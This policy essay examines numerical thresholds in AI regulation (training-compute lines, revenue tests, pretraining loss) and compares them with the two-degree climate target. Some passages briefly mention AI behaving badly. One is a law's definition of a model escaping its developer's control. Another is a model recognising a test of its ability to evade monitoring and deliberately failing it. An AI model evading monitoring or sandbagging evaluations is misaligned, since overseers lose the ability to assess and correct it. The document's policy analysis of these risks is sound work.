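Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted both lines into money in March 2024. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a developer would rent Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour, use 8-bit numbers, and get 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed:

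2,000 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 operations per second

8 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per hour

10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) = 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million × $2 = $69.4 million

He then multiplied by 1.5, because training runs break down and have to restart. This gave a cost of about $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25. By the same arithmetic, a training run at the biological threshold of 10^23 operations would cost about $104,000.

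The estimated cost depends a good deal on the assumptions. H100s do 16-bit calculations about half as fast as 8-bit ones, so a developer using 16 bits would pay roughly $208 million to reach the American line. For Nvidia's older A100 chips, Clark calculated $119 million before allowing for breakdowns, or $178 million with the same allowance. All these figures cover only computation, at prices that have since changed.

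Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French developer Mistral had too, and he predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected. Rijo cites the research group Epoch AI, which had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 by June 2025. Only 12 developers had made them, so Clark's prediction has held up better for models than for companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306, and its central forecast for 10^26 is 81.

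### The case for counting computation

The fullest defence of these thresholds is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which argues that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and that it should be used for little else. This argument does not depend on either 10^25 or 10^26 being the right number.

Proponents of compute thresholds rely partly on the link between computation and dangerous capability, which they accept is imperfect. Most of their argument is practical. Training runs are so expensive that developers plan them carefully, so they can estimate the total computation before they start. Capabilities can't be tested until a model exists, and the number of users is unknown until after release, so both measures come too late for a regulator who wants to hear about a dangerous model before anyone builds it.

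Outsiders can also check the number of operations. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, ten thousand chips would need about a year to reach 10^26. A data-centre owner would almost certainly notice a customer renting that many chips for that long, and can check the total without learning the customer's trade secrets.

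Because computation costs money, the line also exempts developers who could not afford to comply. A university laboratory with a budget of $1 million could tell from that figure alone that it was exempt from the executive order.

Under this scheme, a company that plans a run above the line notifies the regulator, then tests the model and assesses its risks. The safeguards the model needs depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler would let a regulator require some precautions based on the compute count alone, as long as the developer can drop any that prove unnecessary. They thought the American order and the European act mostly followed this design.

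Unlike legislators in Europe and California, Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They reported that later stages usually added about 1 per cent to pretraining computation, and at most about 14 per cent among the large models they knew of. They also thought it would be impractical to repeat the count after every round of fine-tuning, since other companies often do the fine-tuning. Even an extra 14 per cent matters only for models near the threshold, such as one with 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining, which would then exceed 10^26. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so the choice of which stages to count matters more now than in 2024.

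Some critics thought companies would stay under the line. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy analyst, told TIME that a threshold gives them a reason to get similar performance from less computation, especially if reporting might expose trade secrets. Heim and Koessler reply that with a given design, less computation generally means a less capable and less risky model, so a developer who stays under the line by training less has also reduced the danger. That is a good answer at any given time, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve. Anderljung and colleagues had also noticed that one developer could release a model from just below the line and another could train it further. They suggested light rules for openly released models within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold.

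On a podcast in 2024, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the 10^26 figure itself, asking, "What if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" That would be a serious objection to a limit, but 10^26 was only a trigger. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, made a more technical objection, writing that compute thresholds as governments had implemented them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Frontier AI Regulation* lists Hooker among its 24 authors, but it states that being listed does not imply agreement with everything in the paper.

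Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute had campaigned for California's bill, conceded to the Associated Press that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted, but said they were still the best measure available. People who had drafted such rules also described them to the agency as an imperfect starting point.

### How 10^26 spread

California was the first to copy the 10^26 threshold from the American executive order. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, three months after the order. As passed, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. The two tests were nearly equivalent in 2024, since Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $104 million. As computation got cheaper, more and more models above the compute threshold would have cost less than $100 million and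 fallen outside the bill, because a model had to meet both tests.

The bill also treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. That is more than the estimated total used to train GPT-4.

Wiener defended 10^26 in a letter to Horowitz's investment firm. He argued that the threshold excluded many models known from current evidence to "lack the ability to cause critical harm", since developers had already tested the publicly released ones for highly hazardous abilities. This repeats the reasoning of the July 2023 appendix, with a year of test results added. It supports exempting models below the largest one tested, but not those between that model and 10^26.

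Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. In January 2025 the Biden administration used 10^26 again, in an export control framework that classed advanced AI models above the line as "controlled models". President Trump revoked the 2023 order the same month, and his administration abandoned the export framework in May. For a few months, no American government had a general AI rule in force at 10^26. Yet in July 2025 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described the figure as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". It added that the threshold was intended to rise over time, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a formula to lower it.

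California's second attempt, SB 53, kept the 10^26 compute threshold. Legislators changed much else, largely to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue test for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. The committee did not list the compute threshold among the changes. Opponents won a higher revenue test but left 10^26 alone, perhaps because the companies they represented were already used to it.

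New York followed with its RAISE Act which, as amended and signed in March 2026, has the same 10^26 line and $500 million revenue test, according to Rijo. Illinois has enacted SB 315. AEI describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Instrument | Compute line | What counts | Money test | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
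| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Integer or floating-point operations in training | None | Notify the government, report security measures, share test results |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Floating-point operations, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | None | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
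| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Integer or floating-point operations in training | Training cost of at least $100 million | Safety testing |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report critical incidents |
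| New York RAISE Act (as signed in 2026) | 10^26 | Training operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Transparency, a safety framework, incident reports |

The American laws that copy the threshold appear to be cases of incorporation, as in the climate texts. A company that has worked out whether its model is above California's threshold does not have to repeat the calculation for New York. In China, an early draft of an AI law also listed training compute among the criteria for identifying "critical AI", so the use of compute as a criterion has spread further than either the 10^25 or the 10^26 threshold.

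Congress could still override the state thresholds. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, June 2026) and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill relies on licensed outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. It would also override the frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). A weaker draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers that autumn would do the same. If either became law, the 10^26 threshold, which remained in state law after the federal order ended, would no longer have effect there, and coverage would depend on Congress's definition.

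### Revenue, deaths and damage

California's law sets numerical thresholds for harm as well as compute. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. People often shorten this to 50 deaths, which leaves out serious injuries. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

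The compute line determines whether the law applies to a developer, and these harms then define which risks to assess. Setting 50 victims beside $1 billion implies $20 million per victim, somewhat more than the roughly $13 million that American agencies typically use as the value of preventing a death. The two values are of the same order of magnitude, but the committee's analysis does not explain how the 50-victim and $1 billion figures were derived.

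The revenue test has more practical effect because it protects smaller companies that cross the compute line later. The line was supposed to exempt small companies by itself, since only rich ones could afford that much compute. But chips get cheaper, and reaching the line, which cost $104 million in 2024, will eventually cost much less.

The revenue test also exempts some heavily funded companies from some duties. It counts the previous calendar year's revenue, including that of affiliated companies, but excludes money from investors. A start-up with several billion dollars of investment and few sales could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models and stay below $500 million. In California it would have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and publish a short account of the model with its release date, languages and intended uses. It would not have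 to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using the model inside the company.

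## Proxies: how well each measure tracks the danger

California's revenue test can exempt a start-up that has few sales and a very powerful model, because revenue indicates how easily a company can afford to comply and has little to do with what its models can do. Revenue, training compute and temperature are all proxies, which are quantities that officials measure in place of the danger a rule addresses, usually because they can't measure the danger itself in time. For example, nobody can count the victims of a cyberattack before a company has trained the model used to help carry it out.

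A higher reading on a good proxy means more danger. The proxy's relation to the harm also stays fixed over time, so a threshold set today will mark roughly the same danger in ten years. People who disagree about policy can still agree on the reading. A driver's blood alcohol does well on all three criteria. The risk of a crash climbs with it, human bodies react to alcohol much as they did fifty years ago, and a court can rely on a blood test.

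The ten-litre threshold for recombinant cultures is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly, since twenty litres of harmless E. coli K-12 are safer than a test tube of Lassa virus. The biosafety levels depend less on a proxy, because committees assign an organism to a level largely by its record of infecting people.

### Temperature

Most of the harm that climate policy aims to limit increases with temperature, and the physics behind this will be the same in 2050 as it was in 1996, when European ministers adopted their limit. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each extra degree, so storms can drop more rain. The damage from a given storm can change as a city builds flood defences or spreads onto a flood plain, but this usually takes decades.

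Scientists have also revised what they expect at two degrees, mostly for the worse, as their knowledge has changed. Coral reefs were as vulnerable to two degrees of warming in 1996 as they are now, but people underestimated that vulnerability.

Some harms do not follow temperature. The oceans become more acidic as they absorb carbon dioxide, however warm the air is. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, they could keep warming below two degrees while the oceans kept acidifying. Ice sheets melt over centuries, so a long period at 1.9 degrees could raise sea levels more than a brief peak at 2.1.

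People disagree more about how to measure warming. The Paris Agreement counts it from "pre-industrial levels" without defining them, and it sets no averaging period. The usual baseline of 1850 to 1900 begins after factories had been burning coal for decades. The IPCC estimates that the world warmed by about 0.1 °C between 1750 and that baseline period, though its uncertainty range includes zero. The climate scientist Piers Forster and colleagues estimated in 2025 that human activity was warming the planet by about 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate, measuring from 1750 would make the date of crossing two degrees nearly four years earlier.

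The averaging period matters more. The World Meteorological Organization combines several temperature records, and its figures put some recent years above the Paris Agreement's lower aim of 1.5 degrees and others below it.

| Period | Warming above 1850–1900 | Above 1.5 °C? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.55 °C | Yes |
| 2025 | 1.44 °C | No |
| 2023 to 2025 | 1.48 °C | No |
| 2015 to 2024 (Forster and colleagues) | 1.24 °C | No |

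The organization's figures have a margin of error of 0.13 °C either way, so even the answer for 2024 is not certain. Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, uses its own record and disagreed with the organization about 2023 to 2025, putting the average for those three years slightly above 1.5 degrees.

Few scientists would say that one hot year breaks the limit, because El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can temporarily raise the global average. The IPCC dates the crossing of a warming level to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds it. This removes most of the effect of El Niño, but scientists can't calculate a 20-year average until ten years after its midpoint. If the world keeps warming by 0.27 °C per decade, the temperature will be almost 2.3 degrees above the baseline when the 20-year average first reaches 2.0. In 2023, Richard Betts of the UK's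 Met Office and colleagues proposed shortening the wait by averaging the past ten years of measurements with a forecast for the next ten, but people could then argue about the forecast.

These disputes amount to one or two tenths of a degree and about a decade of delay. They matter for judging whether governments have broken their promise by a given year, but they hardly affect how well temperature tracks the harm.

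### Training compute

Heim and Koessler connect compute to danger in three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier. Each of these relationships is loose, and on some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them up further. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope with an emergency.

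Each imperfect link between compute and risk makes compute a weaker proxy. Suppose each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, and their errors were unrelated. Compute and risk would then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The 0.8 is made up, but the example shows how three fairly strong links can produce a modest overall correlation, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

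The relation also changes over time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that scale was the main driver of capability for several years, which suited regulators because scaling laws roughly predicted what a larger run would produce. But developers also keep getting more from each operation through better data, designs and training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that such improvements make algorithms about six times more efficient each year.

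To see what this does to a fixed line, suppose that in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, a model needed 10^26 operations to reach some dangerous level of capability. Three years later a developer could reach the same level with far fewer:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 6 × 6) = 10^26 ÷ 216 = 4.6 × 10^23

That is less than a twentieth of the European threshold. At the prices Clark used in 2024, the run would cost about $480,000 instead of $104 million.

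The result depends on the rate. After three years, the developer needs 3.7 × 10^24 operations if efficiency triples each year, and 10^23 if it rises tenfold each year. The sixfold estimate also describes general capability, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall more slowly or more quickly. But even at a threefold rate, a capability that once needed 10^26 operations falls below the European threshold in a little over two years.

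### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence of this drift in an article on 4 December 2026. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used far fewer, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article. Kaplan added that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

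Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, as California's total does, so the two are comparable. A model below 10^26 is not a frontier model under the state's law, however capable it is. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained one model above that threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, noted in a reply to backslashN's post on the disclosure that the company's largest models may well be above it.

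Nesov's reply also shows how badly outsiders can misjudge these totals. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and then had to explain a figure a quarter of that size. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Anyone without access to the developer's or the data centre's records has to guess, and a guess that is four times too high can wrongly place a model above a legal threshold.

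backslashN thought the worst consequence was for proposed international agreements that would let countries share better algorithms while inspectors watch every large group of chips. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the planners assumed, someone could train it on a group of chips too small for anyone to watch. Nesov replied that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. He guessed that new methods had made training about three times more efficient in 2026, so a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would still need 10^26.

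### How many models cross each line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* bases its forecasts on the growth in spending on compute. It starts with all the computation used for AI worldwide and assumes that this grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a historical rate of 6.3 and another researcher's estimate of 3.4, which gets three times the weight. It allocates 40 per cent of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. It then divides this share among large and small models in the same proportions as developers did between 2017 and 2023.

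For 10^26, this gives a central forecast of 81 models by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 45 to 148. The number of new models above the fixed thresholds also rises each year. If a rule instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the central forecast would be 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth.

The forecasters fitted their model to a database of outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates are too high for other companies, as Kaplan says they are for Anthropic, fewer models will have crossed the thresholds than the forecast implies. The database also leaves out many small and obscure models, which makes the forecast count too low. Some of the models counted will never be subject to either government's rules, because developers will offer them only in countries such as China.

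### Two purposes that pull the line apart

A threshold meant to track danger has to fall over time, while one meant to pick out the largest developers has to rise. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, on Heim and Koessler's figures. Even if both thresholds started at 10^26 operations in October 2023, they could quickly diverge.

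| October of | Line that tracks a fixed capability (÷ 6 a year) | Line that tracks the largest runs (× 4 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2026 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After three years the two lines are almost 14,000 times apart. The lower one would cover start-ups and university laboratories with half a million dollars to spend, which the compute threshold was meant to spare. The higher one would exempt a developer whose model has all the capabilities that worried officials in 2023, and many more. The fixed number that legislators chose is becoming less effective both at covering models with those capabilities and at sparing small developers.

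The compute threshold may not need to fall as fast as the table suggests. Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise a threshold as well as to lower it. Tests may show that models above it are harmless, as they did for E. coli K-12, or society may get better at defending itself. If software companies use AI to find and fix their own flaws, a hacking ability that was dangerous in 2023 may do little damage in 2026. But such defences would have to improve about as fast as algorithms do and work against weapons as well as software attacks.

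Heim and Koessler read the European act as aimed at the most advanced models at any given time, so on their reading its threshold should rise with the industry. Anderljung and colleagues, who first suggested 10^26, wanted a formula that would lower it. The two approaches suit different purposes. A regulator that wants to learn about unfamiliar capabilities early should tie the threshold to the size of the largest training runs, while one that already knows which capability it fears should tie it to the compute needed to reach that capability.

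### Hooker's critique and the reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) challenged the assumption that bigger models are more dangerous. She argued that much recent progress came from cleaner data and better training methods. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, also with 8 billion, outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

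These examples exaggerate the problem for compute thresholds because they compare models by parameters, not compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, which works out to roughly 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 operations. Falcon therefore had more than 22 times the parameters but used only about five times the compute. It still performed worse, which supports Hooker's point, and a year of better algorithms would close a gap of about that size.

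Hooker also objected that a count of training operations leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, which can make it much more capable. She argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. She added that the laws left so many details of the count open that developers could exploit them, and cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

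She also complained that the thresholds ignore the harm models already do. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and are more likely to memorise and leak private data, and these effects appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified real difficulties but misdescribed the thresholds, which are meant only as a first filter before tests of the model. They proposed that cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties. It is reasonable to ask a company to notify a regulator on the basis of a crude proxy, but not to ban its model. A European provider can also try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold.

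They thought laws should deal with toxic text, discrimination and leaked data through rules for all models, or for particular uses such as hiring, with no compute threshold. This answers Hooker's complaint about present harms fairly well, if governments pass those rules. It is a weaker answer to her point about prediction, because if the first filter misses a dangerous model, nobody runs the second test.

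Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, ranked by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The index might track danger better, but the percentile would not, because it catches the same share of models every year. If developers released nothing dangerous one year, the top 5 per cent would still face scrutiny, and if half of the next year's models were dangerous, most of them would escape it. A percentile is suited to keeping a regulator's workload steady, much like the relative threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

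### Pretraining loss

If compute becomes a less reliable proxy for danger because developers learn to use it better, a regulator could measure the result of pretraining instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss as that measure.

During pretraining, a model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really did:

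loss = average of −ln(*p*)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it measures the same thing on a different scale. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, has a loss of about 0.904 on OpenAI's own test, which gives a perplexity of about 2.5. On average, its predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens, and it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 40 per cent.

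Pachocki argued that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge body of data. If surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, loss is a natural measure for companies to compare. Loss also avoids the main weakness of compute, because an algorithm that gets more from the same number of operations achieves a lower loss.

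Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but wrote that he did not know what they would be. That range includes 0.693, where a model's perplexity is two and it typically gives the right token even odds. He extrapolated the range from recent progress and did not propose it as the limit. He suggested milestones for companies to reach before crossing a first limit, including a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that several OpenAI employees quickly said the company was not making a specific proposal.

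Developers could soon reach any such limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, which the company measured on a fixed set of text from its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Starting from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876, a developer would need eight years to reach 0.7 at the earlier pace and just under 14 months at the later one.

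Loss can miss large improvements in a model's abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models improved enormously in that time, mainly through post-training and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A regulator watching only the loss would have seen little reason for concern. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the loss curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted it, but OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small.

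### Kaplan's paired scores

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but had three objections to basing a limit on it. His first concerned reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Pretraining loss is fixed before that stage starts, so it doesn't measure any of the resulting improvement. To show this, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists them.

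| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 140 |

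GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranks third in capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher in capability.

The scores come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI with its own preferences about how to slow the industry down, and the table covers only seven models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, judged that loss has held up remarkably well over the years while many benchmarks became obsolete. The table and this judgment can both be right, because loss may follow capability over long periods and large changes but still misrank models of the same generation, which are the close cases where a limit has to work.

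The table also weakens one argument for compute thresholds that leave out post-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pretraining, partly because they expected that post-training would not let a model skip generations and match one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. But o3 started from a loss close to GPT-4o's and still overtook GPT-4.5, which was a larger model than GPT-4o. This one case does not show that post-training can replace a hundredfold increase in compute.

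Kaplan also objected that a company trying to stay within a limit could make its loss look worse with almost no effort, by changing the training mix or the test format, without weakening the model. Compute is harder to game, because lowering the count usually weakens the model.

He also objected that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue goals people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on loss could make models more dangerous even if every company obeyed it.

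### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and this changes the score. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. One company's system divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300:

900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90

900 ÷ 1,300 = 0.69

The second model appears to have reached Pachocki's window, but it predicts the passage no better than the first. Davidmanheim raised this because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to any limit.

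*The weighted perplexity benchmark tokenizer normalized* describes a simple correction: multiply each model's average loss by its own number of tokens to recover the total, then divide both totals by the same token count. In the example, both models would score 0.90. But the companies must also test on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so for now outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall, but not how high they are. A common test would need text that no company had trained on, and someone they all trusted to keep it secret.

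### The AI Futures Project's assessment

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies stop training models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". The three work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down.

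Larsen and colleagues illustrated gaming with a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any token containing Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test would make its loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they expected subtler ones, as well as some cases where it is unclear whether a company is cheating. For example, a developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also change its loss.

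Larsen and colleagues also worried that, while the limit was in place, researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that nobody was allowed to use in a large training run. They call this stock of unused progress an overhang. Someone might steal the algorithms, or a company might abandon the agreement and catch up very quickly. They still thought a temporary limit was worthwhile unless the harm from the later burst of progress outweighed the benefit of the extra time, and they would have liked the proposal much better if it had also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

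They were more pessimistic than Pachocki on reinforcement learning. They thought it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then find ways to build more capable models without lowering the loss, so the danger the limit was meant to track could arrive even if the limit held.

Heim and Koessler's rule about crude proxies applies here because Pachocki proposed using loss as a limit, whereas legal compute thresholds are mainly triggers. Larsen and colleagues accept the greater harm a mistake would do because they think almost any slowdown is worthwhile now. Someone who doubts that would need a better proxy before agreeing to stop.

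Kaplan suggested tracking loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The three additional measures are closer to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to measure. Companies can calculate loss before post-training begins, but they have to finish a model before they can test the final version. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test of its ability to evade monitoring may deliberately fail it.

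## Justification: whether a weak derivation is a defect

A regulator can pick a good proxy and still put the threshold in the wrong place. Temperature tracks most climate damage fairly well, but critics have long objected to the choice of two degrees. They argue that a limit that requires costly action should follow from evidence of harm, that the two-degree limit did not, and that governments should therefore drop or replace it.

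The critics are largely right about the two-degree limit's history, since the German council's data supported 1.5 or 2.5 degrees about as well as two. But they disagree with one another about what should replace the limit, and their opponents doubt that any limit on warming could follow from evidence alone.

### The critics and their replacements

In *Europe's long term climate target*, the economist Richard Tol (2007) accused the European Union of "inadequate methods, sloppy reasoning, and selective citation" in its argument for the target. He found that most research on dangerous climate change discussed methods, or set out the arguments without recommending a number. Cost-benefit analyses did recommend numbers, and all of them favoured a weaker limit. Tol would therefore start by comparing costs with benefits, though he added in *Europe's Climate Target for 2050* (Tol, 2021) that this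 comparison should inform policy, not dictate it.

David Victor, a political scientist, and Charles Kennel, a former director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, published "Ditch the 2 °C warming goal" in *Nature* in 2014. Their main concern was the target's effect on governments. They wrote that it "has allowed politicians to pretend that they are organizing for action" (quoted in UC San Diego's *'Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal'*). They proposed tracking several "vital signs" of the planet, such as the heat stored in the oceans, temperatures at high latitudes, greenhouse gas concentrations and an index of extreme weather. Victor defended the proposal in a reply printed in The New York Times' *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), noting that central banks do not set interest rates by a single indicator.

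Knutti and three colleagues, writing just before the 2015 Paris conference, acknowledged that no scientific assessment had defended or recommended a particular target. They still preferred limiting temperature to limiting ocean heat, for which records are short and unreliable before the 2000s, or sea level, which would keep rising for thousands of years after temperatures stopped rising. They wanted governments to argue less about the final number and more about how to start, because the decisions needed now are much the same for 1.5 degrees as for two.

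Roger Pielke Jr., another political scientist, redid the German council's calculation with newer data. Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, traces the council's figures for past temperatures to an obscure analysis from 1987. He replaces its estimate for the last warm period with one from the IPCC's 2021 report, which puts that period 0.5 to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, and keeps the council's half-degree margin:

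14.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 15.6 °C

Pielke uses the bottom of the IPCC's range and concludes that the original method now gives a limit of one degree above the pre-industrial average of 14.6 °C, which the world has already passed. The middle of the range gives 1.5 degrees, and the top gives exactly two, the council's original limit. Two degrees is therefore still consistent with the newer data, but only as the highest limit the method allows.

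Pielke would rather aim for an energy supply with no fossil fuels. Progress towards that goal is easy to measure, and governments could set it without knowing the climate sensitivity. But the resulting warming depends on when the world reaches the goal, so governments would still have to choose a date and defend it.

### No natural line to find

The critics' argument works only if a limit can be derived from evidence of harm. Most physical changes in the climate are fairly smooth. Global rainfall, for example, rises almost in proportion to temperature. Some effects grow much faster. Knutti and colleagues report that very hot days become about six times as common with one degree of warming and more than 20 times as common with two. Even an increase that steep doesn't determine where the limit should be. They found little evidence of a single danger threshold for the whole planet, and thought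 that if one exists, nobody yet knows where it is.

The danger also differs from place to place. If governments averaged the limits that suit each region, about half the world would face more warming than its own limit allows. If they tried to protect every region, the world would probably have passed the safe limit already. Climate scientists can describe both outcomes, but choosing between them means deciding whose losses to accept.

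No replacement avoids this difficulty. A set of vital signs needs a threshold for each sign, and someone has to decide how to weigh a bad reading on one against a good reading on another. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf mocked the idea with an invented news story set in 2027, in which world leaders drop the two-degree target and agree to limit the heat in the oceans to 10^24 joules.

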